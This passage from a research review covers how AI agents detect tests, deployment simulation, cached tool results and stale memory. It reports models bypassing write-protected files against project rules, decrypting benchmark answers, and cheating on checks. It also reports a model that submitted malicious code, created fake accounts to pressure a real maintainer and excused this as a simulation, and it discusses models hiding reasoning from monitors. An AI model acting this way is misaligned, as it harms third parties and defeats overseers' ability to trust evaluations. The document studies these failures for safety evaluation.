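| Separate copy calls the conversation a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |
| Model states that someone is testing its alignment | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |

Simulated conversations were much closer to real use. The separate copy classified 5.1% of them as tests, and all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use. Its reasoning suggests it mostly relied on obvious features of the traditional tests, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called `solution.py`. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved homework or users trying out the model.

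The comparison favours the simulation in two ways. Everything in a simulated conversation except the last response is real, so the copy was judging mostly real text. GPT-5.2 was also continuing its own earlier conversations, whereas in a forecast the new model continues another model's conversations. The conversations came from ChatGPT, so the low rates may not apply to coding agents with simulated tools.

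Odd tool results can also lead a model to mention being tested. A reply in the comments on a forum post about the research, also titled *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, says this happens in both real and simulated conversations when a tool returns an error or when a file has changed since the model last read it. A cache that returns an old version of a file could have the same effect.

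### Openings written by another model

In a replay, the new model inherits a situation that it did not create. Let h be the opening of a conversation, D_Y(h) the share of model Y's conversations that begin with h, and p_X(c | h) the probability that model X shows behaviour c in its next response. The forecast and the real rate are then

r(X → Y) = Σₕ D_Y(h) p_X(c | h)

r(X) = Σₕ D_X(h) p_X(c | h)

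The rate forecast by replay differs from the real rate if the two models lead their users into different situations. Suppose an older coding agent runs into a write-protected file in 10% of sessions, and a newer agent that attempts more runs into one in 30%. The newer agent removes the protection in half of these cases. Replaying the older agent's sessions with the newer agent would forecast that it removes protection in 5% of sessions, but the real rate will be 15%.

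The replayed opening may also change how the new model behaves in a given situation. If the older model asked permission before every step, the new one may do the same. The new model may also detect that it did not write the earlier responses attributed to it (researchers call this prefill awareness) and treat the conversation as artificial.

Comparing r(5.4 → 5.2) with r(5.4 → 5.4) captures all of these effects, and the two values differed by at most a factor of about 2.5. So in chats, replaying another model's openings causes limited error when the two models are closely related. This may not hold for long agent sessions or for models from different companies.

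Much older openings make forecasts worse. Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 in which users talked to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The WildChat forecasts are still useful to outside researchers, who have no access to OpenAI's private conversations.

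Within a single release, the typical week-to-week change in misbehaviour rates was larger than the typical change between one release and the next, although updates to the model's instructions may explain some of this. This variation is a reason to use the newest conversations available.

Other researchers use the openings of real sessions to create situations that would rarely occur by chance. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) describes one such method, LURE (Live-Usage Replay Evaluations), which Ivanov and Africa introduced in 2026. LURE replays a real agent session and adds a single request that tests the model's alignment. Because the tester chooses this request, the results show what the model does in that situation but not how often the situation arises. Deployment simulation can estimate how often a behaviour occurs because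 it keeps the user's own last message.

Lim and Neo's own method continues the session for up to three exchanges. They cut 100 real Claude Code sessions partway through. A language model, the auditor, then wrote the user's next messages and the tool results, steering each session towards a chosen situation. A judge found these sessions about as realistic as the originals and more realistic than scenarios an auditor had invented from scratch.

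In one situation, the agent had to edit a file and found it write-protected. Three models, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, bypassed the protection in 87–94% of sessions. An agent might reasonably take the protection for a mistake, so Lim and Neo added a written project rule against editing such files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then stopped bypassing it entirely, but Kimi K3 still did so in 13 of 100 sessions. A random sample of real conversations might need to be very large to reveal this difference, because few would contain both a write-protected file and an explicit rule.

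The auditor invents the tool results without access to the full code, so this method can also produce plausible but false results. In one session, Kimi K3 wrote that an invented file identifier looked like a "fake mocked value". A scan of 900 sessions for suspicion of being tested found five uncertain cases and no clear ones.

That scan did not test whether the models noticed that another model had written the opening. All 100 openings came from Claude Code, and none of the three tested models is a Claude model, so each was continuing work begun by another company's model. Lim and Neo acknowledge that this may have changed the models' behaviour. Without sessions in which each model continues its own work, nobody can tell how much of the difference between the three models comes from their reactions to Claude's openings.

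## Can a model tell recorded or simulated results from real ones?

Models can often tell simulated results from real ones, and newer models are better at it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that models from 2025 could barely tell simulated sessions of ordinary coding work from real ones. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with newer models, two of which picked out the simulated session more than 80% of the time. In both studies, a language model invented the tool results. No published study appears to have tested whether models notice cached or replayed results, so the evidence on those is indirect.

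People usually worry that a model that recognises a test will behave better than in ordinary use and so look safer than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model may also behave worse, because it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. A model that thinks the lamp shop is simulated might check every order with unusual care, or it might order 500 lamps because nobody will have to pay for them.

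Capability scores can be wrong for the same reason. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised the search benchmark it was working on and decrypted the answers.

### Suspicion from the task and from the environment

Souly and colleagues call a model's suspicion that it is being tested task-driven when it comes from what the model has to do, and environment-driven when it comes from how the user and the tools respond. A request to make another AI system less willing to report wrongdoing looks like a test even if every file is real, because few people ask for that. A request to fix a bug is ordinary, but the situation starts to look odd if a file's contents change between two reads for no visible reason.

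Caching and replay can make an ordinary task look artificial. Because they affect only the environment, a strange task will still look strange even if the replay is perfect.

Suspicion caused by the task also does less harm to a forecast of how the model will behave in real use. If real users make the same strange request, the model will probably be about as suspicious of them as it was of the tester, so the test remains a fair sample of its behaviour. But a contradiction that only the test harness produces doesn't occur in real use, so any change in behaviour it causes is a measurement error.

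### How researchers measure suspicion

The simplest method is to search the model's output and written reasoning for remarks about tests. This catches only remarks that the model writes down and the researchers can read. Souly and colleagues found no such remarks in GPT-5's output, but they had no access to its reasoning.

Written reasoning is also becoming a weaker guide. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

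One of these properties is the need to write out hard reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the experiments, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. Earlier models had managed only six-minute problems. Recent models were also better at leaving a particular topic out of their reasoning when researchers asked them to. Such a model could notice a test without mentioning it, but these experiments don't show how often that happens in practice.

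Researchers can instead show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. The answer can depend heavily on how the question is worded. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about transcripts from two benchmarks of practical work. The model called at most 5% of them tests when asked about the motive behind the interaction, but over 89% of the same transcripts when asked where the interaction came from. Models also mistake real sessions for tests, sometimes with great confidence.

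Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, reduce these problems by making the model choose. A judge model reads one test transcript and one real transcript and decides which is more realistic. Over N pairs, the realism win rate is

W = (number of pairs in which the judge takes the test for the real session) / N

The judge's accuracy at spotting the test is 1 − W, so a judge that guesses will have a W of about 50%. Finding every transcript suspicious doesn't lower W, because the judge must choose the more realistic one in each pair.

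The result still depends on which real sessions the researchers use. If those are all routine and the test involves a threatened shutdown, the judge can identify the test by the threat, without looking at any tool results. The judge also has an easier job than the agent, because the judge compares finished sessions side by side and knows that one of them is a test.

Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore treat the suspicion a model voices as a lower bound on what it notices, and the realism win rate as closer to an upper bound. The upper bound assumes that the judge answers honestly, but a model could recognise a test and deny it. Li and colleagues note that neither they nor earlier researchers have checked for this.

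### Ordinary coding work and sabotage tests

Souly and colleagues started from Petri, an open-source testing tool in which one language model, the auditor, simulates the user and the results of the tested model's tool calls. They found that the auditor often generated suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results. To fix this, they inspected the traffic of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and copied its tools and its way of managing the conversation.

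The real sessions came from UK AISI's own use of Claude Code. A language model summarised the task in each one, and the auditor simulated a new session for the same task, so any difference between the two should have come from the environment. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 was best at telling real sessions from simulated ones, with 62% accuracy (a realism win rate of 38%). Most of the other models scored below 50%.

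Claude Sonnet 4.5 had produced all the real sessions, while each judge had produced the simulated ones it was judging, so differences in style could have hidden flaws in the simulation or added false clues. Li and colleagues later found that a model's style affects how real its transcripts look. Six judges all rated real sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic, and which model wrote a transcript explained 11% of the variation in scores.

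The same simulation did not hide the purpose of sabotage tests, in which the model worked as a research assistant inside Anthropic and had chances to spoil safety research unnoticed. Every model that Souly and colleagues asked to compare these sessions with real ones found the tests more artificial, often because of the high stakes. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned first and 26.5% when it didn't, compared with 17.1% and 12.7% for the Opus 4.5 preview.

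No model sabotaged the research. That is reassuring about models that believed the scenario, but it says less about those that suspected a test.

Kissane and colleagues tested whether real materials make simulated sessions more convincing. Their five main scenarios were designed to see if a model would cheat by changing checks it had been told not to change. In each one, the auditor asked the model to fix a bug but included a check that no code could pass. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases raised the average realism win rate from 4.6% to 32.8% over 50 audits. The judge, Sonnet 4.5, still identified about two thirds of the tests.

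Real materials helped far less when the task was strange. In another scenario, the model saw alerts that it would soon be shut down and had a chance to prevent this. With real materials alone, the win rate stayed near zero. Rewriting the scenario to be more detailed and plausible raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding real materials to the rewrite raised it only to 19.3%.

For one of the cheating scenarios, Kissane and colleagues also examined the judge's reasons when it correctly identified the test. With real materials, it called the session "too clean" much less often. It cited inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor had to track a more complicated codebase. This is the closest evidence available on stored results, which can contradict each other in similar ways.

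### Newer models and better simulations

Ahlqvist and colleagues tried two ways to make simulations more convincing. In critique refinement, the auditor drafts four versions of its next message or tool result. A copy of the tested model criticises each draft, and the auditor revises the draft twice. The copy then compares the versions in pairs, and the version it rates most like real use goes into the session.

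Their other method, DISH, runs the tested model inside a real agent harness, such as Claude Code for Anthropic's models or Codex CLI for OpenAI's. The instructions, tool definitions and automatic reminders are real, but the auditor still supplies the tool results.

| Realism win rate | Petri, all scenarios | With critique refinement | Petri, coding scenarios | With DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
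| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Each model judged the tests it had taken. Both methods helped, although DISH's gains were statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still recognised more than nine in ten of the tests.

Many of these scenarios were dramatic, so the task itself may have revealed that they weren't real. To separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment, Ahlqvist and colleagues took the first user message from 50 real Claude Code sessions, simulated the rest and compared each simulation with the original. Neither method reached a 20% win rate for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8, so something in the environment must have revealed which sessions were simulated.

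This is a much worse result for evaluators than the near-chance accuracy in UK AISI's case study. The gap is probably due in part to newer models. The two studies also used different simulations, and comparing two sessions that begin with the same message may make small differences easier to see.

A weaker judge can rate the same kind of simulation as much more realistic. In a variant of the experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, as the judge, the simulation's realism win rate was 66% before any refinement and 83% after it, meaning that Haiku usually found the simulated session more realistic than the real one. With Opus 4.7 as the judge, the rates were 3% and 11%. A realism win rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model was the judge.

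Refining audits for realism also tended to move them away from what they were supposed to test, because real sessions rarely contain dramatic temptations. An evaluator could end up with a convincing session that no longer tests the behaviour of interest. The problem was worst for GPT-5.5, whose critiques took the purpose of the test into account only 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8.

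EvalDetectBench offers a broader comparison, with 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. Li and colleagues choose up to five questions that work well for each judge, such as whether anyone would suffer if the answer were subtly wrong. If vₖ is 1 when the judge's answer to question k points to a test and 0 otherwise, a transcript's score over K questions is

P(eval) = (1/K) Σₖ vₖ

A judge's AUROC is the chance that a random test transcript gets a higher score than a random real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The 12 judges' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

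These scores combine both sources of suspicion, and many of the benchmarks contain exam questions that are easy to recognise whatever the tools return. The benchmark can measure a cache's effect only if someone runs the same tasks with and without the cache.

Li and colleagues also studied replayed conversations by removing up to nine messages from the end of real conversations and having another model rewrite them. Conversations that Claude had begun still looked more real than those that GPT or Gemini models had begun. Williams and colleagues replace only the last response in their deployment simulations, so the model that wrote the opening may affect how artificial the conversation looks. However, OpenAI found rates of suspicion close to those in real use.

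Suspicion is even more common in the latest models. In a test before release, UK AISI found that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility of an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Considering a possibility is weaker than believing it, and these were safety tests rather than everyday tasks. But when the rate is already this high, counting such remarks does little to distinguish a good simulation from a bad one.

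### Cues that stored results could give

A model might notice that a result is stored or simulated in several ways. There is evidence for only some of these, and most of it is about simulators.

| Cue | How it could arise | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions, such as the old stock level after an order | A cache ignores the order, or a simulator forgets it | Measured for simulators: a judge cited inconsistent tool results |
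| Overly clean output | A simulator or a hand-written store leaves out clutter and warnings | Measured for simulators: a judge cited it often |
| Names or numbers that look made up | A simulator fills in details it doesn't have | Anecdotal: Kimi K3 remarked on a file identifier in Lim and Neo's sessions |
| Errors, or files that differ from the last reading | A recording lacks the request, or two stores disagree | Anecdotal, in both real and simulated sessions |
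| Wrong dates | A recording or snapshot comes from an earlier day | Plausible only |
| Exact repeats, including timestamps and request numbers | A cache returns the same stored result twice | Plausible only |
| Instant replies | A cache answers without running the tool | Plausible only |

Even the measured cues are only the reasons a judge model gave for its choice, which may not be its real reasons. Nobody has removed the cues one at a time to see how much each one matters.

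Recorded results should look less unnaturally clean than simulated ones, because they keep the clutter of the original output. But dates are probably more likely to expose a recording than a simulation. An agent that runs the `date` command on a live machine and then reads a saved news page may notice that the latest story is six months old.

An instant reply is probably a weak cue that a result was recorded, because a language model can't tell how long a tool call took unless the harness includes timestamps or the agent times the call itself. In TVCACHE's database tasks, a cache hit saved only about 50 milliseconds, which few agents would have a reason to measure.

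Contradictions between results deserve more attention, because a model can find them by comparing two results in its own context. In StableToolBench, people couldn't reliably tell a single simulated result from a real one. Similarly, a stored reading of 12 lamps looks normal alone and becomes odd only when it follows a confirmed order for five.

How much a cue should change a model's mind depends on how often it also occurs in real use. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a session is a test become

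odds after the cue = odds before the cue × P(cue | test) / P(cue | real use)

Suppose contradictory readings occur in 10% of tests and 2% of real sessions. If a model thinks an ordinary purchase has a 5% chance of being a test, one contradiction raises that to about 21%. If a strange task has already made the model think the chance is 60%, the same contradiction raises it to about 88%. A small flaw in the environment can therefore make a model highly confident that it is being tested when the task has already made it suspicious.

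But live services have caches too. If the real shop's website often takes a minute to update its stock level, the contradiction is about as common in real use as in tests, and a well-informed model should learn little from it about whether it is being tested. Removing every such flaw from a test could even make the test look cleaner than the real site.

### When a model takes real results for a test

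Models also mistake real conversations for tests. Kissane and colleagues found that when both conversations in a pair were real, Sonnet 4.5 tended to pick harmful or unusual requests as the tests. Gemini 3 Pro did this less. When Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 answered harmful requests from real users, they mentioned a possible test about 1% of the time.

Such a mistake may do little damage in ordinary chat, but an agent with access to real systems can do much more. In July 2026, UK AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills on a simulated network with internet access enabled. The model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

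*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines the most serious run. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. It called the people involved "personas" and reasoned that they were part of the exercise. Among other things, it argued that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files.

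One explanation is that the model made an honest mistake about where it was. If so, better evidence should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by restarting Mythos 5 just before the attack from a summary of its work so far. They added evidence to the summary that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. A tool simulator supplied the results from then on.

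After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would cause harm and was out of scope. But it still attacked in every observed sample, even with 16 additions. When a section telling it not to attack was also added, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the six other models tested also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people.

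These results suggest that the model's claim about a simulation was at least partly an excuse for what it was already doing, which Järviniemi and colleagues call motivated reasoning. One weakness of the follow-up is that its tools really were simulated, so a model that noticed would have been right to think that nobody could be hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this analysis because it recognised the simulation too often. The original attack doesn't have this weakness because it took place on the real internet.

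In four other incidents, the testers themselves gave Claude models instructions that wrongly described the setting as a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had left the connection open, and the models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

Replay harnesses can create the same danger if they pass unrecorded requests to live systems, as TRACE does when a developer enables that option. An agent that has seen a dozen obviously recorded pages may reasonably assume that the next one is recorded too, and so place a real order on a live page.

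### Does the belief change what a model does?

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) state in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of tests has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Some of the most direct evidence comes from an experiment described in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, in which Anthropic researchers suppressed internal activity patterns in Sonnet 4.5 that represent fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. This fits the worry that models behave well because they suspect a test, although suppressing those patterns may have affected more than the model's beliefs about tests.

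Telling a model that it is in a test has had mixed effects. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line describing the environment as a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. It covers a single environment, and the line was the most revealing of several tried earlier. Still, the difference between the two models suggests that older results may not apply to current models.

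*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. In the tests, agents encountered warnings, restrictions or obstacles during a long task. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, whereas the usual worry is that models behave better when tested. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed wrong about the test's purpose.

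In a follow-up experiment, telling the agent that it was in a test did not significantly change its score. Telling it the correct purpose of the test raised its score substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered it. A model that thinks the tester wants a finished task may ignore a warning when the test is meant to check whether it obeys the warning.

More realistic simulations have not produced a consistent change in behaviour either. Kissane and colleagues found no significant difference in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated after the realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. An older model, Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more in the realistic sessions, but the margin of error was wide. Perhaps whether these models believe a session is real doesn't affect how often they cheat. Or perhaps a model changes its behaviour only once it is nearly certain that a session is real, and simulations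 that a judge still detects two thirds of the time are not realistic enough to show the effect.

With critique refinement, Ahlqvist and colleagues recorded more worrying behaviour from Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but less from GPT-5.5. They attribute much of this to the sessions' content becoming subtler and more gradual. GPT-5.5 often took drastic steps in the original sessions, such as emailing a regulator, but seldom had a reason to in the more realistic, refined sessions. The change in behaviour therefore doesn't show what the models believed.

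The size of the effect is still unknown for the newest models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's safety report on Mythos 5.2. A judge model scored reviews of Mythos 5.2's internal activity and classed 43% of audit sessions as ones where awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But the report gives little indication of whether those choices became better or worse, so readers can't tell which way to correct the results.

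If Hsu and Arnesen's explanation is right, a faulty cache could distort a score without making the model more certain that it is in a test. An agent in the lamp shop that sees an unexplained 12 after its order might decide that the real purpose is to see whether it reports discrepancies. It would then stop buying lamps and write a report, and the grader would count the order as a failure.

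## Do agents know how old their information is?

Agents usually can't tell how old a piece of information is unless the harness shows them. In the only direct test, models made poor use of the timestamps they were given, though those models all date from 2025 or earlier.

An agent can get old information from three sources. A cached tool result may already be out of date when it arrives. The agent's memory, the notes saved from earlier sessions, may have become outdated since it was written. A result from earlier in the same session stays in the context, the text that the model reads at each step, even if the tool would now return something else. In the lamp shop, the agent may read "12 in stock" in all three cases, whether or not somebody has bought a lamp since. The cached result is the hardest to catch because it looks like the agent's newest information.

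### Do agents notice that time has passed?

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether agents repeat a tool call after enough time has passed. They built 1,864 conversations across 76 scenarios, from baggage rules to stock prices. In each conversation, the agent has already called a tool, and the user then asks a question that the earlier result could answer. Every conversation has three versions, which differ only in the delay before the question. The delays average three seconds, three minutes and three hours for fast-changing scenarios, and three minutes, three days and three months for slow-changing ones.

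At least five people judged whether the agent should call the tool again in each version. Cheng and colleagues kept the 3,016 cases, out of 5,592, that had a clear verdict. Let C₁ be the share of cases needing a new call in which the agent makes one, and C₀ the share of the other cases in which it calls anyway. The score is then

½ [C₁ + (1 − C₀)]

Guessing, always calling and never calling all score 50%.

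Without timestamps, the three versions of a conversation are identical, so low scores are expected. The best of 18 models scored just above 55%. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%. Most models called tools more often when they had timestamps, whether or not people wanted a new call, so C₁ and C₀ both rose.

When Cheng and colleagues stated the elapsed time outright ("2 minutes passed"), most models did no better and a few gained 1 to 4 points, so difficulty subtracting one time from another doesn't explain the poor results. The models seem to have ignored the information. Timestamps appeared in at most 3.2% of the written reasoning of any Qwen3 model. Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when the elapsed time was similar, so they may use the number of turns to estimate how much time has passed. That estimate would fail for a cached result,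 which arrives in the latest turn even though its data is older.

A general reminder to consider elapsed time had little effect. Detailed rules with examples helped o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI reasoning models, but few others. Training models on some of the scenarios greatly improved their performance on the rest, even for models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Newer models may have learned to account for elapsed time, but nobody appears to have repeated the test on models from 2026.

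The score also counts a needless call and a stale answer as equally bad, which they rarely are. Calling again is worthwhile when pL > c, where p is the chance that the earlier result is now wrong, L is the cost of acting on a wrong result, and c is the cost of another call. A web search costs about half a cent at the price Zhai and colleagues give. If acting on a wrong stock level costs the lamp shop $10, another check at that price is worthwhile whenever p is above 0.05%. An agent that always checks would score 50% on this test but might still serve the shop well.

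### What if the agent gets a warning?

A more recent experiment used newer models but varied whether a file had changed, not how much time had passed. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, put a false statement into a file, let the agent read it, and then restored the true text. The agent had to answer a question that depended on the statement. There were 40 tasks, and these are the shares of correct answers:

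| | No warning | Notice that the file changed | Agent must view the exact change | Harness corrects the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50% | 65% | 90% | 100% |
| GLM 5.2 | 37.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60% | 77.5% | 95% | 100% |

Without a warning, the agent could not have known about the change unless it looked again. Some of its correct answers may have come from training, since the questions are from HotpotQA, a public collection based on Wikipedia.

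The second column shows that 22.5–42.5% of the answers were still wrong after a simple notice, depending on the model. In the GLM 5.2 runs, the agent reread a file after the notice in 18 tasks and got 17 of them right. In the other 22, it reread nothing and got 6 right, although in 14 of those 22 tasks the notice came only as it was about to answer. So the notice helped mainly when it led the agent to reread a file.

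Liu and colleagues' system, Concord, determines for the model when file contents in its context are out of date. It records which file each result came from. When the file changes, Concord corrects the old text in the context, or removes it and tells the agent to reread the file. The prototype detects only edits made through one editing tool, and it can't repair a plan or summary that the agent has already based on the old text.

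### Outdated memories

Saved memory has attracted more research. One problem is that many memory systems retrieve the notes whose wording best matches the question, and an old note about the stock level matches as well as a new one. In *StaleBench* (2026), a benchmark built partly on real facts that changed over time, this kind of search returned the outdated version 53% of the time.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests what models do when both the old and the new information are available. The benchmark has 400 scenarios, each with three questions. In each scenario, a user mentions something early in a long history of conversations and later says something that makes it outdated, without pointing out the change. In a Type I conflict, both remarks concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In a Type II conflict,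 a change in one fact undermines another, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg.

The first question asks directly whether the old fact still holds. The second assumes it does, for example by requesting a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day, and the model should object to that assumption. The third is an ordinary request, such as one for a commute plan for the week, that the model can answer well only by applying the new fact.

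| | Type I: detects | Type I: objects | Type I: applies | Type II: detects | Type II: objects | Type II: applies | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 30% | 71% | 69% | 14% | 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% | 4% | 39% | 42% | 3.5% | 23% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41% | 1.5% | 42% | 25% | 1.5% | 23.5% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% | 2% | 29% | 9% | 2% | 17% | 15.7% |
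| Qwen3.5-9B | 36% | 1% | 21.5% | 21.5% | 0% | 7.5% | 14.6% |

The other four models scored below 10% overall. Models rarely objected to outdated assumptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 92% of Type I changes when asked directly but objected to only 30% of questions that assumed the old fact. An agent whose user writes "since we have 12 lamps in stock" may therefore accept that number, even if a later result in its context shows 7.

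Some of the Type II failures may be reasonable. In one of Chao and colleagues' examples, a user who has settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat. The expected conclusion is that the user has moved, but the user could instead be on holiday in Arizona.

Adding a memory system didn't solve the problem. LightMem, the best of the five existing systems tested, retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the direct questions, but even with that evidence it got 56% of them wrong. It had usually kept both the old and new notes without marking either as outdated. Chao and colleagues built CUPMem, which decides which old notes to retire as soon as new information arrives, much as a cache with invalidation removes lookups that a command has affected. CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68%. Most of the gain came from detecting changes and objecting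 to outdated assumptions. It scored only 32% for Type I and 43% for Type II on applying the new fact, below Gemini 3.1 Pro without a memory system.

### Walking with an old map

STALE grades answers, but an outdated memory can also lead an agent into a harmful action. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Memory Lies*, had agents cross an 8-by-8 grid of ice with holes in it. Each agent had a note for each of the 64 squares, marking that square as safe or dangerous. The notes were correct until the experimenters turned some ice into holes and some holes into ice. Scattered changes made 9.4% of the notes stale on average, clustered changes made 14.1% stale, and changes during the walk made 14.3% stale by the end.

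The agent also saw the whole current grid at every step, as text or as an image, so it could have ignored its notes. These results are for clustered changes with the grid as text. Each cell gives the share of 250 attempts that reached the goal, then the share that ended in a hole.

| | No notes | Outdated notes | Notes after the model removed those it judged stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.8% / 28.0% | 14.4% / 74.4% | 32.8% / 31.6% |
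| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% / 30.0% | 40.4% / 49.6% | 49.6% / 31.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 80.0% / 8.0% | 80.0% / 12.0% | 82.0% / 10.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 83.2% / 1.6% | 74.8% / 21.6% | 83.2% / 10.0% |

With outdated notes, GPT-4o fell into a hole in three quarters of its attempts, even though the text it was given listed every hole. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and the effect was much smaller for Qwen3.6-Plus. The GLM-5.1 results may be unreliable, because the published success rates without notes and with checked notes are identical for all three kinds of change, which would be an odd coincidence.

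The same four models were good at finding stale notes when asked to compare them with the text. Their average F1 score, which combines the share of stale notes a model finds with the share of its flags that are correct, was above 0.88 out of 1. So GPT-4o could spot the conflict when asked to, but often didn't act on it while walking. When the grid was shown as an image, Qwen3.6-Plus still scored 0.887, but GLM-5.1 scored only 0.067, and its explanations showed no sign of doubt.

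When a model could barely read the image, outdated notes were better than none. GLM-5.1 reached the goal in 0 of 90 image attempts without notes and 16 of 90 with them, while GPT-4o's successes rose from 4 to 12. These samples are small, but the pattern makes sense because about 86–91% of the notes were still correct. For the same reason, a harness may help the agent by returning an old cached result when the live tool is down, provided the agent knows the result is old.

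### What memory tests can show about caches

Only Cheng and colleagues varied the age of a tool result, while Liu and colleagues varied whether a result was still true. *StaleBench*, *STALE*, and Sun and Zhang tested only memory. No published study appears to have given agents cached results of different ages and measured whether the agents noticed.

The memory tests apply only partly to caches. In STALE, the latest remark is always the reliable one, so a model that relies on whatever it read last would do well. With a cache, the latest reading can be older than an earlier one. In the lamp shop, the old 12 arrives after the order, so relying on the latest reading is a mistake. A high score on STALE is therefore weak evidence that an agent can cope with a cache.

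A low score on Type II conflicts is more informative. To doubt the second 12, the agent must infer that its order should have changed the stock level, just as it must infer that a broken leg rules out cycling. But the agent has that clue only if it caused the change itself. If another customer bought the lamps, nothing in the agent's context contradicts the cached result, unlike in STALE and the ice grid, which always include the newer information.

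### Stored pages in commercial web tools

Many agents already read stored web pages in ordinary use, because several providers serve them by default. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* guide warns that the tool caches results and may not return a page's latest version. *網頁擷取工具*, the Chinese edition of a later version, says developers can switch the cache off, but advises doing so only when the user explicitly wants the latest content or the source changes quickly. The switch is part of the tool's settings, so an agent that suspects a page is old apparently can't bypass the cache itself.

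Google's Gemini models have a similar tool. Google's *URL context* page explains that the tool looks for a page in an internal store first and fetches it live only if it isn't there. The tool can therefore read brand-new pages but may miss changes to pages already in the store, and Google Cloud's *URL context* page warns that some of the information may be stale.

OpenAI's default for developers is the opposite. According to its *Web search* guide, searches have live access unless the developer sets `external_web_access` to false. AWS has a setting of the same name, but according to its *Web search* page, search and page fetching use stored content if the developer leaves the setting out. If AWS has no stored copy of a page, the model may tell the user that it doesn't have the page, or it may answer from the best information it has.

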